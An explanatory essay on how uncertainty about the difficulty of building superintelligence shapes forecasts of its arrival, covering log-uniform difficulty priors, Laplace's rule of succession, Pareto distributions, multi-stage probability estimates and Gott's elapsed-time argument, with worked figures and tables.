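# Difficulty priors: how not knowing how hard superintelligence is constrains forecasts of its arrival

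## The argument and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it or knows how much work, money or computing power it would take, so any forecast of its arrival depends on a guess about how hard the problem is. A difficulty prior states that guess explicitly as probabilities spread over a range of possible difficulties, rather than as a single figure. The forecaster then adjusts those probabilities as evidence comes in.

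If superintelligence were trivial to build, somebody would have built it by now. Nobody has, so it is not trivial. If it is very hard, it is a long way off. When it arrives depends on where its difficulty lies between trivial and very hard.

This two-sided argument is a reconstruction, though parts of it appear separately in the literature. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, use one part as a premise: if human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably produce it before too long. They accept this premise almost without comment and focus on examining others. Owen Cotton-Barratt gives another part in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), where he argues that people who have worked on a problem without solving it, and who would have recognised a solution, have learned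 that the problem needs at least as much effort as they have spent.

### Definitions

In this literature, a problem's difficulty is the total effort people must spend to solve it, which can be measured in work, money or computing power. Cotton-Barratt treats difficulty as a fixed threshold, which is a simplification because luck and talent also matter.

A prior is a set of degrees of belief before taking some piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the updated set. Both words are relative to that evidence, which can cause confusion. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, Tom Davidson considers what it would be reasonable to believe about the arrival of advanced AI before looking at specific plans for building it. He calls the result a prior, but it already takes into account that nobody had succeeded by the end of 2020, so it is a posterior relative to that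 failure.

The hazard rate is the chance of success in the next unit of time or effort, given no success yet. A forecaster may think that a problem will very probably be solved this century and still put the hazard rate for next year at only one in fifty.

Forecasters often predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI in place of superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord gives some rough markers for transformative AI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026): the AI could take over from humanity if its aims were bad, or it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord also warns that people use each of these terms differently, so two forecasters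 who name different years may have different events in mind.

### Why difficulty goes on a logarithmic scale

The difficulty of some hard problems is fairly predictable. Cotton-Barratt's example is giving a laptop to every child, an enormous job that repeats one known task, so anyone with a price and a head count can estimate the cost. Building an economically efficient fusion reactor or a machine superintelligence is different, because people need to solve such problems only once and there may be no set of similar cases from which to estimate the difficulty. Cotton-Barratt says that we do not know how hard these problems are even to an order of magnitude (within a factor of ten). His rough test for this kind of ignorance is that, for any figure, one should be at most 30% confident that the difficulty lies between that figure and ten times that figure. The 30% threshold is adjustable.

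Disagreements about superintelligence easily pass this test. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay about a possible future approach to AI, estimates that taking that approach from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence would require perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. It notes that the scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years going into the same gap in capabilities. The figures differ by more than four orders of magnitude. The essay concedes that its low estimate is unusual, and the estimate concerns a method that nobody has found yet, so it is weak evidence that superintelligence is easy, but much better evidence that people who have thought hard about the question do not share even a rough idea of how much work it would take.

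An ordinary scale handles a range like this badly. Suppose a forecaster considers anything from one person-year to a million person-years possible, and spreads probability evenly over that range. Nine-tenths of the probability then falls above 100,000 person-years, so a forecaster who meant to express ignorance ends up confident that the problem is enormous. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold step takes up the same space, so an even spread gives one-sixth of the probability to each of the six steps between one and a million. That is still an assumption, but it fits better with not knowing the order of magnitude. An ordinary scale works well for the laptops, where the open question might be whether the bill will be 20% higher or lower.

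### Easy inventions that came late

The claim that a trivial technology would already exist depends on somebody having tried to make it. The history of weaving shows that such a technology can go uninvented when nobody tries.

A weaver makes cloth by passing a shuttle, which carries the crosswise thread, over and under the lengthwise threads on a loom. Weavers had passed the shuttle from hand to hand for thousands of years when John Kay patented the flying shuttle in 1733. He added a wooden box on either side of the loom to catch the shuttle and a string to jerk it across at great speed. In *Is innovation in human nature*, Anton Howes, who studies the inventors of the British Industrial Revolution, points out that Kay needed no special understanding of science and added only some wood and string. Kay applied them to wool, which had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages. Howes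 quotes the nineteenth-century inventor Bennet Woodcroft, who wrote that millions of skilled workers had woven in the ordinary way for more than five thousand years before anyone found a means of speeding it up. Howes argues that improving the loom had simply not occurred to them.

The explanation is plausible but hard to verify. *The Precocious Mechanization of a Global Industry* (O'Brien 2019), a survey of scholarship on the English cotton industry, finds almost no surviving evidence of how Kay came up with the idea. However he did, people wove a great deal during those five thousand years but, as far as anyone can tell, rarely searched for a better way to weave. The passage of time is evidence that a problem is not easy only if people spent that time trying to solve it.

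Jason Crawford thinks that puzzles of this kind are rarer than they look. In The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* (2022), he measures the delay only from the point when an invention is technically possible and has a market. Technical possibility may depend on scientific knowledge, parts, materials or manufacturing methods. Aeroplanes needed the internal combustion engine, and skyscrapers needed cheap steel girders. Even then, Crawford regards a delay of several decades as normal for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and a delay of centuries as normal before that, because few people were inventing anything. He could not see why navies took until the late 1700s to signal with flags until he read an essay by Howes, which showed that sailors first needed telescopes on board to make out the flags at a distance. He says he cannot immediately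 think of a delay that his model leaves unexplained.

That record is less impressive than it sounds, since a model that permits so many causes of delay can fit nearly any delay. The model does distinguish two reasons an easy-looking technology may not exist yet. People may not have looked for it, or they may have looked but lacked something they needed. The computer is a good example of the second. An essay from The Roots of Progress argues that nobody could have built a practical computer until the vacuum tube amplifier arrived in 1907. Inventors had strong economic and military motives, and some completed working machines without vacuum tubes, but the tubes made computing roughly a thousand times faster.

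Unlike with weaving, many people have been looking for advances in AI. Davidson describes the work up to 2020 as a sustained effort, so lack of interest can't explain the absence of superintelligence. A missing input is harder to rule out. If superintelligence needs more computing power than anyone has yet had, decades of failure on smaller machines reveal little about how much work will remain once larger ones exist. The remaining work might even be fairly easy, as flag signalling was for a navy with telescopes.

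Historians also disagree about how reliably people make the discoveries that are available to them. O'Brien comes close to calling it sophistry to say that the great textile inventions would have emerged sooner or later anyway. If O'Brien is right, Shulman and Bostrom's premise deserves more scrutiny than they gave it. But O'Brien's case rests on a handful of inventors. Crawford observes that big, obvious opportunities attract many parallel efforts, and where that happens the outcome should depend less on whether one person has the idea.

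### Hard problems that are not far off

The difficulty of a technology is the amount of effort needed to build it, so a very hard technology is not necessarily many years away. The time needed is proportional to the difficulty only if people put in effort at a steady rate. If the total effort spent so far on a problem doubles every year, a problem ten times as hard takes only a little over three years longer.

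Carl Shulman similarly argues that AI researchers are now running through the orders of magnitude of possible inputs much faster than they used to, and that with enough computing power they could eventually run an artificial evolution large enough to find AGI. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* broadly agrees with the part about evolution, but does not accept that the argument makes AGI very likely very soon. It says that setting up such an evolution would take significant new ideas and massive engineering, and it expects a real attempt to produce basically nothing. The objection is fair, because effort comes in several kinds, and rapid growth in computing power shortens the wait only as far as computing power can substitute for ideas.

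It is also difficult to know whether a problem is very hard. In 1903 the *New York Times* estimated how long it would take to develop a real flying machine. Starting from the time a bird would need to evolve wings, the writer concluded that mathematicians and mechanics working together without pause might manage it in one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about two months later. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts the episode and mentions that two years earlier Wilbur Wright himself had despondently guessed a thousand years. The episode shows that a person can be very close to a solution, or even about to find it, and still think the problem nearly hopeless, though one example does not show that people usually overestimate difficulty.

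### Two hidden assumptions

Both sides of the argument assume that superintelligence is possible. A reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay asked how long someone should practise a levitation spell from the Harry Potter books before expecting it to work. Cotton-Barratt conceded that he should have stated the assumption. His estimates apply only if the problem has a solution, and anyone who doubts this must account for that doubt separately.

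There is little doubt that human-level intelligence is possible, because evolution has already produced it. Shulman and Bostrom caution against inferring much more than that. Any being able to ask how hard intelligence is to evolve will find that intelligence evolved among its own ancestors, even if this happened on only one living planet in an unimaginably large number. On some views of how to reason about such cases, our existence is therefore a much poorer guide to how hard human-level intelligence is to produce than to whether it is possible. The human brain also doesn't strictly prove that anything far above the human level can exist.

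The argument also assumes that people would recognise success. This is easy with a fusion reactor, which either sells electricity at a profit or does not, but AGI has no comparable test. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, with superintelligence as the clear air above. The cloud has an obvious edge when seen from the valley, but hikers who climb into it meet a gradually thickening haze and cannot say at which step they entered. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the leading AI systems of the day already counted as AGI. Ord sets the bar somewhat higher but agrees that the matter is open to debate. Anyone who accepts the *Nature* piece's view must reject the premise that nobody has built AGI yet, so for them the argument does not apply to AGI. It applies better to superintelligence, because Ord's hikers all eventually agree that they are above the cloud. Even then,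 forecasters may still be unable to say afterwards in which year AI crossed the threshold.

### What the argument leaves open

Suppose that all the assumptions hold and that researchers have spent a thousand person-years without success. The forecaster who gave equal probability to each tenfold step between one person-year and a million can now rule out the three lowest steps. The failure doesn't favor any of the three remaining steps over the others, so each now has a probability of one-third. Success could come after a few thousand person-years in total, or it could take close to a million.

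People usually know a little more than the fact that past attempts have failed. Cotton-Barratt remarks that another $100 spent on fusion today will almost certainly not solve the problem today, because the solution is clearly not that close. Such knowledge narrows the range slightly further but seldom fixes a date. When the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first one would be ready for testing in six years, though *If Anyone Builds It* points out that this would have been very valuable information. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) concluded that, with so little information about how far away superintelligence is, one should use a broad probability distribution over its possible arrival dates.

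Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen took the same ignorance as a reason to forecast a different event. Their working paper *Predicting AGI*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in its *New Paper*, tries to predict when researchers will first have a clear idea of how much further progress they need, rather than when AGI will arrive. They compare this to forecasting when an aircraft will start taxiing to the runway and leaving the time of take-off for later.

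## Difficulty as an unknown amount of effort

A forecaster who knows only that past effort was not enough can still estimate how likely the next piece of effort is to succeed. In Cotton-Barratt's simple model, effort solves the problem once it reaches a threshold, D. Because D is unknown, the forecaster's estimated chance of success rises gradually with effort, although success itself would come all at once.

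### The formulas

On a logarithmic scale, a very uncertain forecaster's beliefs about D would probably form a wide, smooth curve with a single peak. Cotton-Barratt replaces this curve with a log-uniform prior, which gives the same probability to every order of magnitude between x, the least effort that could plausibly solve the problem, and y, the most it could plausibly take. The prior gives no probability to values outside that range.

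The chance of success by the time effort reaches z is the fraction of the box to the left of z. Using natural logarithms (ln), the whole box is ln(y/x) wide and the part to the left of z is ln(z/x) wide, so:

chance of success by effort z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If the box runs from one person-year to a million, the chance of success within the first thousand person-years is 50%.

If people have spent z and failed, the forecaster cuts off the part of the box to the left of z and scales up the rest. What remains is ln(y/z) wide. One more unit of effort covers a strip ln((z+1)/z) wide, which is very close to 1/z once z is large. Dividing the strip by the remaining width gives:

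chance of success with the next unit of effort = 1 / (z ln(y/z))

On a logarithmic scale, doubling total effort always covers a distance of ln 2, wherever it starts, so the chance of success in the next doubling is ln 2 / ln(y/z).

### Why failure raises one chance and lowers another

Suppose researchers have spent one person-year on a problem without success, and the problem could take at most a million. Six orders of magnitude remain, and the next doubling of effort has a 5.0% chance of success. If they reach ten person-years without success, the next doubling has a 6.0% chance. But that doubling now takes ten more person-years, and the first of those has only a 0.8% chance.

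| Person-years spent without success | Orders of magnitude left | Chance in the next doubling | Chance in the next person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 6.0% | 0.83% |
| 100 | 4 | 7.5% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 10.0% | 0.014% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 15.1% | 0.0022% |

Each time a tenfold step fails, its probability shifts to the remaining steps, so each of them becomes more likely to contain the solution. But each step also contains ten times as many person-years as the one before it, so the probability per person-year falls. Success can therefore become more likely in the next doubling of effort even as it becomes less likely in the next person-year. How fast effort is growing determines which change matters more for forecast dates.

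The model's estimates become implausible near its upper limit. After half a million person-years of failure, it makes success in the next doubling certain, only because the forecaster chose a million as the limit. The chance of success per person-year stops falling at about 37% of the limit and then climbs steeply. A forecaster who sees that much effort fail ought to doubt the limit. The Pareto distribution, a common alternative, has no upper limit, but Cotton-Barratt thinks people may find it easier to guess a sensible limit than the number that sets a Pareto distribution's shape.

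He offers the box only as an approximation for the stretch of difficulty that researchers are about to cover. In the example he draws, it is rarely off by much more than a factor of two over the middle of the range. A log-uniform prior also can't extend forever in both directions, because its probabilities would not add up to one.

### How the width of the range matters

finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, uses the same box to show what goes wrong when people replace a wide range with a single best guess. Suppose the world is going to spend 1,000 person-years on a problem before some deadline, and a new group could add another 1,000. If the group's best guess for the difficulty is 1,500 and its members treat that figure as certain, they will expect their work to make the difference between failure and success. With a log-uniform prior from 100 to 10,000 person-years,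 the chance that it does so is 15%. With a prior from one to a million, it is 5%.

In a comment on that essay, Cotton-Barratt added that a single figure can also make people too pessimistic. A group whose best guess was 5,000 person-years would conclude that its extra work was useless, even though it would still have that 5% chance under the widest of these priors. A single figure for difficulty likewise produces a single forecast date, which leaves out the chance that success comes much earlier or much later.

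### When the box is the wrong shape

Cotton-Barratt lists several situations in which the model fails, including when people already know a slow, repetitive method that would certainly work. If that method takes 100,000 units of effort, the difficulty cannot be higher than that, and much of the probability may be at exactly that value. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that no quicker method exists and spreads the other 70% log-uniformly between one and 100,000. After 10,000 units of effort without success, there is about a two-thirds chance that the slow method is the only one. Doubling the effort to 20,000 units then has just under a 10% chance of success, whereas a log-uniform distribution alone would give it 30%.

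The opposite happens when part of the work is predictable. Suppose a project needs 1,000 units of routine work plus a piece of research that could take anything from one unit to a million. The total can't be less than 1,000, and there is an even chance that it is no more than 2,000, because the research is as likely to take less than 1,000 units as more. Success is impossible until the routine work is done, and quite likely soon afterwards. A forecast for AI could follow this pattern if developers would need a large data centre whatever the right algorithm turned out to be.

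People may also see that success is not close, as with the extra $100 for fusion, but the formula never gives the next unit of effort a zero chance of success. This does not much worry Cotton-Barratt, because he wants to know how valuable extra research is, and a short period when success is clearly out of reach has little effect on that. It matters more for forecasting a date, since people may most want to know about the next few years. The simplest fix is to move the left edge of the box to the minimum effort that researchers can see they will need. If they have put in ten person-years and can see that they will need at least a hundred in total, the forecaster should move the edge to a hundred.

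The problem might also be impossible. A reader of the Global Priorities Project essay asked how to update on failure when both the difficulty and the possibility of success are in doubt, and Cotton-Barratt replied that the box makes this fairly simple. Suppose someone starts out 90% sure that a problem is solvable, with a difficulty between one and a million person-years. A thousand person-years of work would fail half the time if the problem were solvable and every time if it were not. After that much failure, the person should be 82% sure that the problem is solvable. The chance of success in the next doubling of effort is then about 8%, compared with 10% if the problem were certain to be solvable.

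### A bad idea or a hard problem

Cotton-Barratt's model counts all effort equally towards the threshold, but in practice researchers put their effort into particular ideas, some of which could never work. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the economist Nicholas Wu (2026) models a researcher who can think up a new approach at any time, at a fixed cost. A flawed approach never succeeds, while a valid one succeeds after a random amount of work, which is smaller on average if the problem is easy than if it is hard. The researcher doesn't know whether an approach is valid or whether the problem is easy. One of Wu's examples is a computer scientist trying to build AGI who knows neither the right design nor the scale at which it would start to work.

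If the researcher knew how hard the problem was, the best policy would be to put a fixed amount of effort into one approach, drop it for good if it had not succeeded, and think up another. The researcher would learn nothing about the other approaches from one that failed.

When the difficulty is unknown, the best policy includes returning to earlier approaches. Wu proves that the researcher should always work on whichever approaches have had the least effort so far, and should add a new one only when all the existing ones have reached a certain level of effort, which rises with each new approach. The researcher takes the first approach to the first level, thinks up a second and takes it to the same level, and then divides their time between the two until both reach a higher level, when it becomes worth thinking up a third.

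An example from Wu shows why returning to an abandoned approach makes sense. Each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach succeeds after an average of half a unit of effort if the problem is easy and one unit if it is hard. The researcher should abandon the first approach after 1.06 units. By then their confidence that it is valid has dropped to 41%, and their belief that the problem is hard has risen to 60%. They spend another 1.06 units on the second approach and fail again. Now they are 69% sure that the problem is hard, and their confidence in the first approach has gone back up to 43%, even though they have done no more work on it. The second failure makes it more likely that the first approach was sound and needed more time. The expected rate of success from returning to the first approach still falls slightly,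 but the appeal of a new approach falls by more.

In Wu's model, effort on a flawed approach carries no information about difficulty, because it would have failed on an easy problem too. If researchers work on the same few approaches for long enough without success, they should conclude that all of them are flawed, and their estimate of the difficulty should gradually return to its starting value. So an ideal researcher never stops thinking up new approaches, unless the hard version of the problem is impossible, in which case they eventually stop.

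More effort also cannot make up for a lack of ideas. If each approach has a 10% chance of being valid and researchers try only five, their chance of success cannot exceed 41%, however much effort they put in. A forecaster who counts person-years or computing power would miss this limit. Wu also finds that an entrepreneur who pays to find new ideas but receives only part of the reward will try too few of them, which is one reason the same spending could produce less progress in one field than in another.

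The model is too simple to predict dates. It has only two levels of difficulty, its approaches all look equally promising at the start, and it describes what an ideal researcher should do, which may be far from what AI companies do. Still, it gives a good reason not to infer difficulty from decades of failure without asking how many different approaches people tried.

### A difficulty made of parts

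A large problem usually breaks down into smaller ones. Cotton-Barratt warns that one of them may account for nearly all of the difficulty. In that case, progress on the others helps very little, and the parts already solved are a poor basis for estimating the difficulty of the whole.

The log-uniform model shows how easily this can happen. Suppose solving a problem requires solving all five of its parts, and the difficulty of each is independently log-uniform between one person-year and a million. The chance that at least one part takes more than 100,000 person-years is 60%, compared with 17% for a problem with a single part. In half of all cases, the hardest part takes at least six times as much effort as the next hardest. A team could therefore solve four of the five parts and still have most of the work ahead. The assumption of independence matters because a single discovery that made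 all five parts easy would remove much of the effect.

Progress across a research field can be smooth even when each problem in it is all-or-nothing. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt considers a field with many separate problems whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude, where harder problems are no more rewarding than easier ones. Each doubling of total resources then brings roughly the same benefit. In one spreadsheet example, he took 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and spread the work evenly over those still unsolved. When total resources rose from 200 to 1,000 units, the rate of return fell to about a quarter, not far from the one-fifth that a strictly logarithmic law would give.

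This regularity does not show where a particular problem lies in the range. Cotton-Barratt suggests going back to the single-threshold model if one discovery matters much more than the next biggest. Superintelligence would probably be such a discovery, so AI research could produce steady returns whether superintelligence is close or far off.

### Multiplying ten steps

Forecasters can also estimate the chance that each part of a problem will be finished by a given date and multiply the results. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less, including the cost of any robot bodies needed, and that companies have deployed at scale. This is a much higher bar than AGI alone. They estimate the chance of each step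 assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | no longer an obstacle |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
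| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| **All of them** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The judges of the contest had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier argued, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, that products of probabilities like this one tend to come out too low. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six stages with a 50% chance of surviving each. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the prediction-market estimate was 74%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than Silver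 had thought, which should raise his chances in the remaining stages. Yudkowsky says that people find it hard to adjust their estimates far enough when they only imagine the early successes.

He gives two further reasons. Some routes to the outcome may skip stages. People also avoid probabilities close to 100%, so a sceptic can make nearly anything look unlikely by listing more stages. If someone never gives a stage more than a 90% chance, multiplying ten stages together gives at most 35%.

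Others have defended the method. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics an egregious case of the fallacy, and Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). One reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay complained that the name blurs the difference between dividing a forecast into stages and doing it badly. Another quoted a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used stages all the time.

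Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They admit that a product of ten probabilities is almost certain to be small, but deny that they left out alternative routes, because their steps do not depend on any particular algorithm. Their only firm technical assumption is that transformative AGI by 2043 would run on semiconductor chips. They also say that they estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. In a world on its way to transformative AGI, they expect chip factories and power plants to be built much faster, but also a higher risk of war and regulation. They got 41% when they applied the same steps to 2100, which they offer as evidence that the 2043 figure is low because the deadline is short.

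The result for 2100 shows that the method can produce a high number, but not that the estimates for 2043 are right, because someone who underestimated how strongly success in one step predicts success in the next could make the same mistake at both dates. A list of separate hurdles also tends to hide the fact that one step can make up for a shortfall in another. Suppose AGI needs a total improvement of four orders of magnitude from better hardware and better software, and each is equally likely to supply one, two or three orders of magnitude. Requiring at least two from each gives a 44% chance of success. Requiring only that the total reach four gives 67%, because three from one can make up for only one from the other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combine hardware and software in this way when they estimate the running cost, so the criticism is weaker there than it would be against a cruder list.

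They also defend their estimate in an appendix by comparing transformative AGI to one face of a weighted twenty-sided die. They describe twenty futures without it and two with it, which would suggest a starting estimate of 9%. But they concede that someone who listed two futures without it and twenty with it could just as well start from 91%. The comparison shows that giving an estimate as low as 0.4% need not be arrogant, but it gives no reason to prefer that estimate to a higher one.

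Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate is also very sensitive to small disagreements in the same direction. If each of the ten steps were half as likely to fail as they think, the overall probability would be 12%, thirty times their estimate. That would mean, for example, an 80% chance of inventing the algorithms instead of 60%, and they themselves call that step hard to judge. Most of the pessimism comes from the technical steps, since removing the five steps about regulation, delay, war, pandemics and depression would raise the estimate only to 1.1%.

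## Difficulty as an unknown chance of success each year

In Cotton-Barratt's threshold model, researchers are certain to succeed once they have put in enough effort. A forecaster can instead assume that they have the same unknown chance of success every year. If that chance is one in ten, the problem is fairly easy and takes ten years on average, while a chance of one in a thousand makes it hard, with an average of a thousand years. The forecaster starts with a prior over the chance and updates it as the years pass without success. This approach measures effort in years, so it treats every year of research as equal.

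### Laplace's rule of succession

In the early nineteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined drawing balls at random from an urn that holds black and white balls in unknown proportions, putting each one back before drawing another. He asked how likely the next ball is to be black if the first n are all white.

Laplace assumed at the start that every possible fraction of black balls, p, was equally likely. If the fraction is p, the chance of drawing n white balls in a row is (1 − p)^n, so after seeing them he weighted each value of p by that number. The chance that the next ball is black is the weighted average of p, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

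chance of success on the next trial = ∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1 / (n + 2)

A trial is a unit of time or effort counted as a separate attempt. If s of the n trials have succeeded, the same reasoning gives a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will. The forecaster in effect starts with one success and one failure already counted, which statisticians call virtual. The virtual success keeps the estimate above zero when no trial has succeeded yet.

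Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He assumed the sun had risen 1,826,213 times in 5,000 years, so the rule gives a chance of about one in 1.8 million that it will not rise tomorrow. He added that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident that it will. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), many critics ignored this caveat and rejected the rule because the estimate was absurd. The rule is meant for people who know only the record of successes and failures.

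Forecasters who apply the rule to AI usually start counting in 1956, when Dartmouth College hosted a summer workshop on making machines think. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2026, there have been 70 failed years, and the rule gives a 1 in 72 chance of success in 2027. The chance of failure in all of the next ten years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81, so the chance of success within ten years is 12.3%.

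### The answer depends on the length of a trial

Each draw from the urn is a natural trial, but time has no obvious unit, so the answer from Laplace's rule depends on how time is divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without recording an earthquake and want to know the chance that the next ten years will also be quiet. The first counts each decade as one trial and gets 2/3. The second counts each year as a trial and gets 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, or about 52%. Splitting each decade into N trials gives (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches one-half as the trials get shorter.

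The two seismologists disagree because they started from different priors without noticing. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however long the trial is. So before any observations, the first seismologist gave a quiet decade a chance of one in two, and the second gave it one in eleven.

A forecast for AI made in 1956 would have had the same fault. Someone counting in decades would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, someone counting in years 91%, and someone counting in days near certainty. At the end of 2026, the three methods give 11.1%, 12.3% and 12.5% for the next ten years. This agreement supports the estimates less than it seems to, because all three include the same virtual success.

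### Sevilla and Erdil's repair

Sevilla and Erdil remove the arbitrary unit of time by replacing separate trials with a continuous rate, λ, the average number of successes per year. The chance of no success in t years is then e^(−λt). They look for a prior over λ that stays the same whether the forecaster measures time in years or in days. Changing the unit multiplies every rate by a constant, and only a prior proportional to 1/λ keeps its form. This prior gives equal weight to every order of magnitude of the rate.

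After S successes in T years, this prior gives a chance of (T/(T + t))^S that the next t years will bring none. The formula works for earthquakes, but for something that has never happened, S is zero and the formula gives a 100% chance that it never will. This is because the prior puts infinite weight on rates close to zero, and no number of years without a success can remove it.

Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success. Mathematically, this multiplies the prior by λ, which cancels the 1/λ and leaves a flat prior, in which all rates are equally likely. With both integrals running from zero to infinity:

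chance of no success in the next t years = ∫ e^(−λ(T + t)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λT) dλ = T / (T + t)

The seismologists now get 10/20, or one-half, whichever unit they use. The essay *Survival Times and Probabilities* derives the same formula from the flat prior.

### What the formula gives for AI

At the end of 2026, T is 70 years. The chance of success within ten years is 10/80, or 12.5%, and the median wait is another 70 years.

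| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.4% |
| 2036 | 12.5% |
| 2056 | 30% |
| 2096 | 50% |
| 2126 | 59% |
| 2656 | 90% |

The most likely single year for AGI to arrive is 2027, even though half of the probability lies after 2096. AGI can first arrive in 2096 only if researchers fail in every earlier year, so the chance that it first arrives that year is 0.36%. The later years together have most of the probability because there are so many of them.

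The chance for the coming year also falls with each year of failure. It was 1 in 11 at the end of 1966 and 1 in 71 at the end of 2026, though the problem itself need not have changed. Suppose the chance of success was either 10% every year or 1% every year, and a forecaster initially considered the two equally likely. The forecaster would give the first year a 5.5% chance. Twenty years of failure would be likely if the true chance was 1% and unlikely if it was 10%, so after them the forecaster would be 87% sure of the lower figure and would give the next year only a 2.2% chance.

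In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) compares this to watching an atom of an unknown radioactive isotope. The longer the atom lasts, the longer an observer should expect it to keep lasting, because its survival so far means it is probably one of the more stable isotopes. Its physical properties stay the same throughout. Similarly, a falling hazard rate for AGI is no sign that researchers are getting worse at their work or running out of ideas.

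The long tail persists only if the flat prior includes rates extremely close to zero. If a forecaster is sure that the chance of success is at least 1% a year, the median wait after 70 years of failure drops from 70 years to about 32, and very long waits become much rarer. A firm belief that researchers are making some minimum amount of progress would therefore change the forecast substantially.

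### The Pareto distribution

The formula T/(T + t) describes a Pareto distribution with shape 1. For a Pareto distribution with shape a, the chance of waiting at least another t years is (T/(T + t))^a. The chance of success before the elapsed time next doubles is always 1 − 2^(−a), which is 50% for shape 1. The hazard rate is the shape divided by the time elapsed so far, so it falls over time. *the lindy effect* (2012) contrasts this with human lifetimes, in which the hazard rises with age, and with the decay of atoms, in which it stays constant.

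With shape 1, the average wait is infinite because very long waits are not rare enough to keep it finite. Ord regards the median as safer to use because the average depends entirely on waits far longer than any observed.

*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) uses a Pareto distribution to forecast the start of taxiing, the point at which researchers have a clear path to AGI. It justifies this choice by dimensional analysis, a connection with stable distributions, and Laplace's rule with an unknown hazard rate.

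Dimensional analysis, which is reasoning from units, implies that if the time elapsed so far is the only length of time a forecaster has to go on, the chance of waiting another t years can depend only on the ratio of t to that elapsed time. Pareto distributions of any shape have this property, and only they keep it as the years without success accumulate. Stable distributions are the patterns that the sum of many independent quantities can settle into. If the quantities are delays and a few of them can be enormous, the sum has a long tail like that of a Pareto distribution, with a shape that depends on how common the enormous delays are. The first two justifications therefore support the Pareto family without fixing the shape, and Laplace's rule, with its flat prior, is needed to get shape 1.

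According to a summary of the paper, its model gave a 20% chance that taxiing would begin between 40 and 90 years later, provided it had not already begun. Shape 1 gives the same figure for a forecaster counting from 1956 and writing in 2013, after 57 years, since 57/97 − 57/147 is 20%. AGI would arrive later still, by however long the taxiing takes.

In its announcement of the paper, MIRI quotes the practical conclusion that people should put much more emphasis on short-term strategies than they would under a less skewed distribution with the same median. For example, a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 2096 with a standard deviation of 25 years gives AGI less than a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, while the Pareto distribution with the same median gives 12.5%. A long median wait is therefore little guide to the next decade unless the forecaster also states the shape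 of the distribution.

### Gott's argument from elapsed time

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same formula without mentioning rates. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old. He reasoned that if there was nothing special about the timing of his visit, there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the Wall during the middle half of its existence. In that case, it would last for between a third of its current age and three times its current age, or between 2.66 and 24 more years. The Wall fell 20 years later, and Gott published the method in 1993.

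By the same reasoning, there is an even chance that we are in the first half of any process, so the median remaining time equals the time elapsed. The chance that a process of age T lasts at least another t years is again T/(T + t). If the process is humanity's failure to build AGI, there is a 95% chance that it will last between 1.8 and 2,730 more years.

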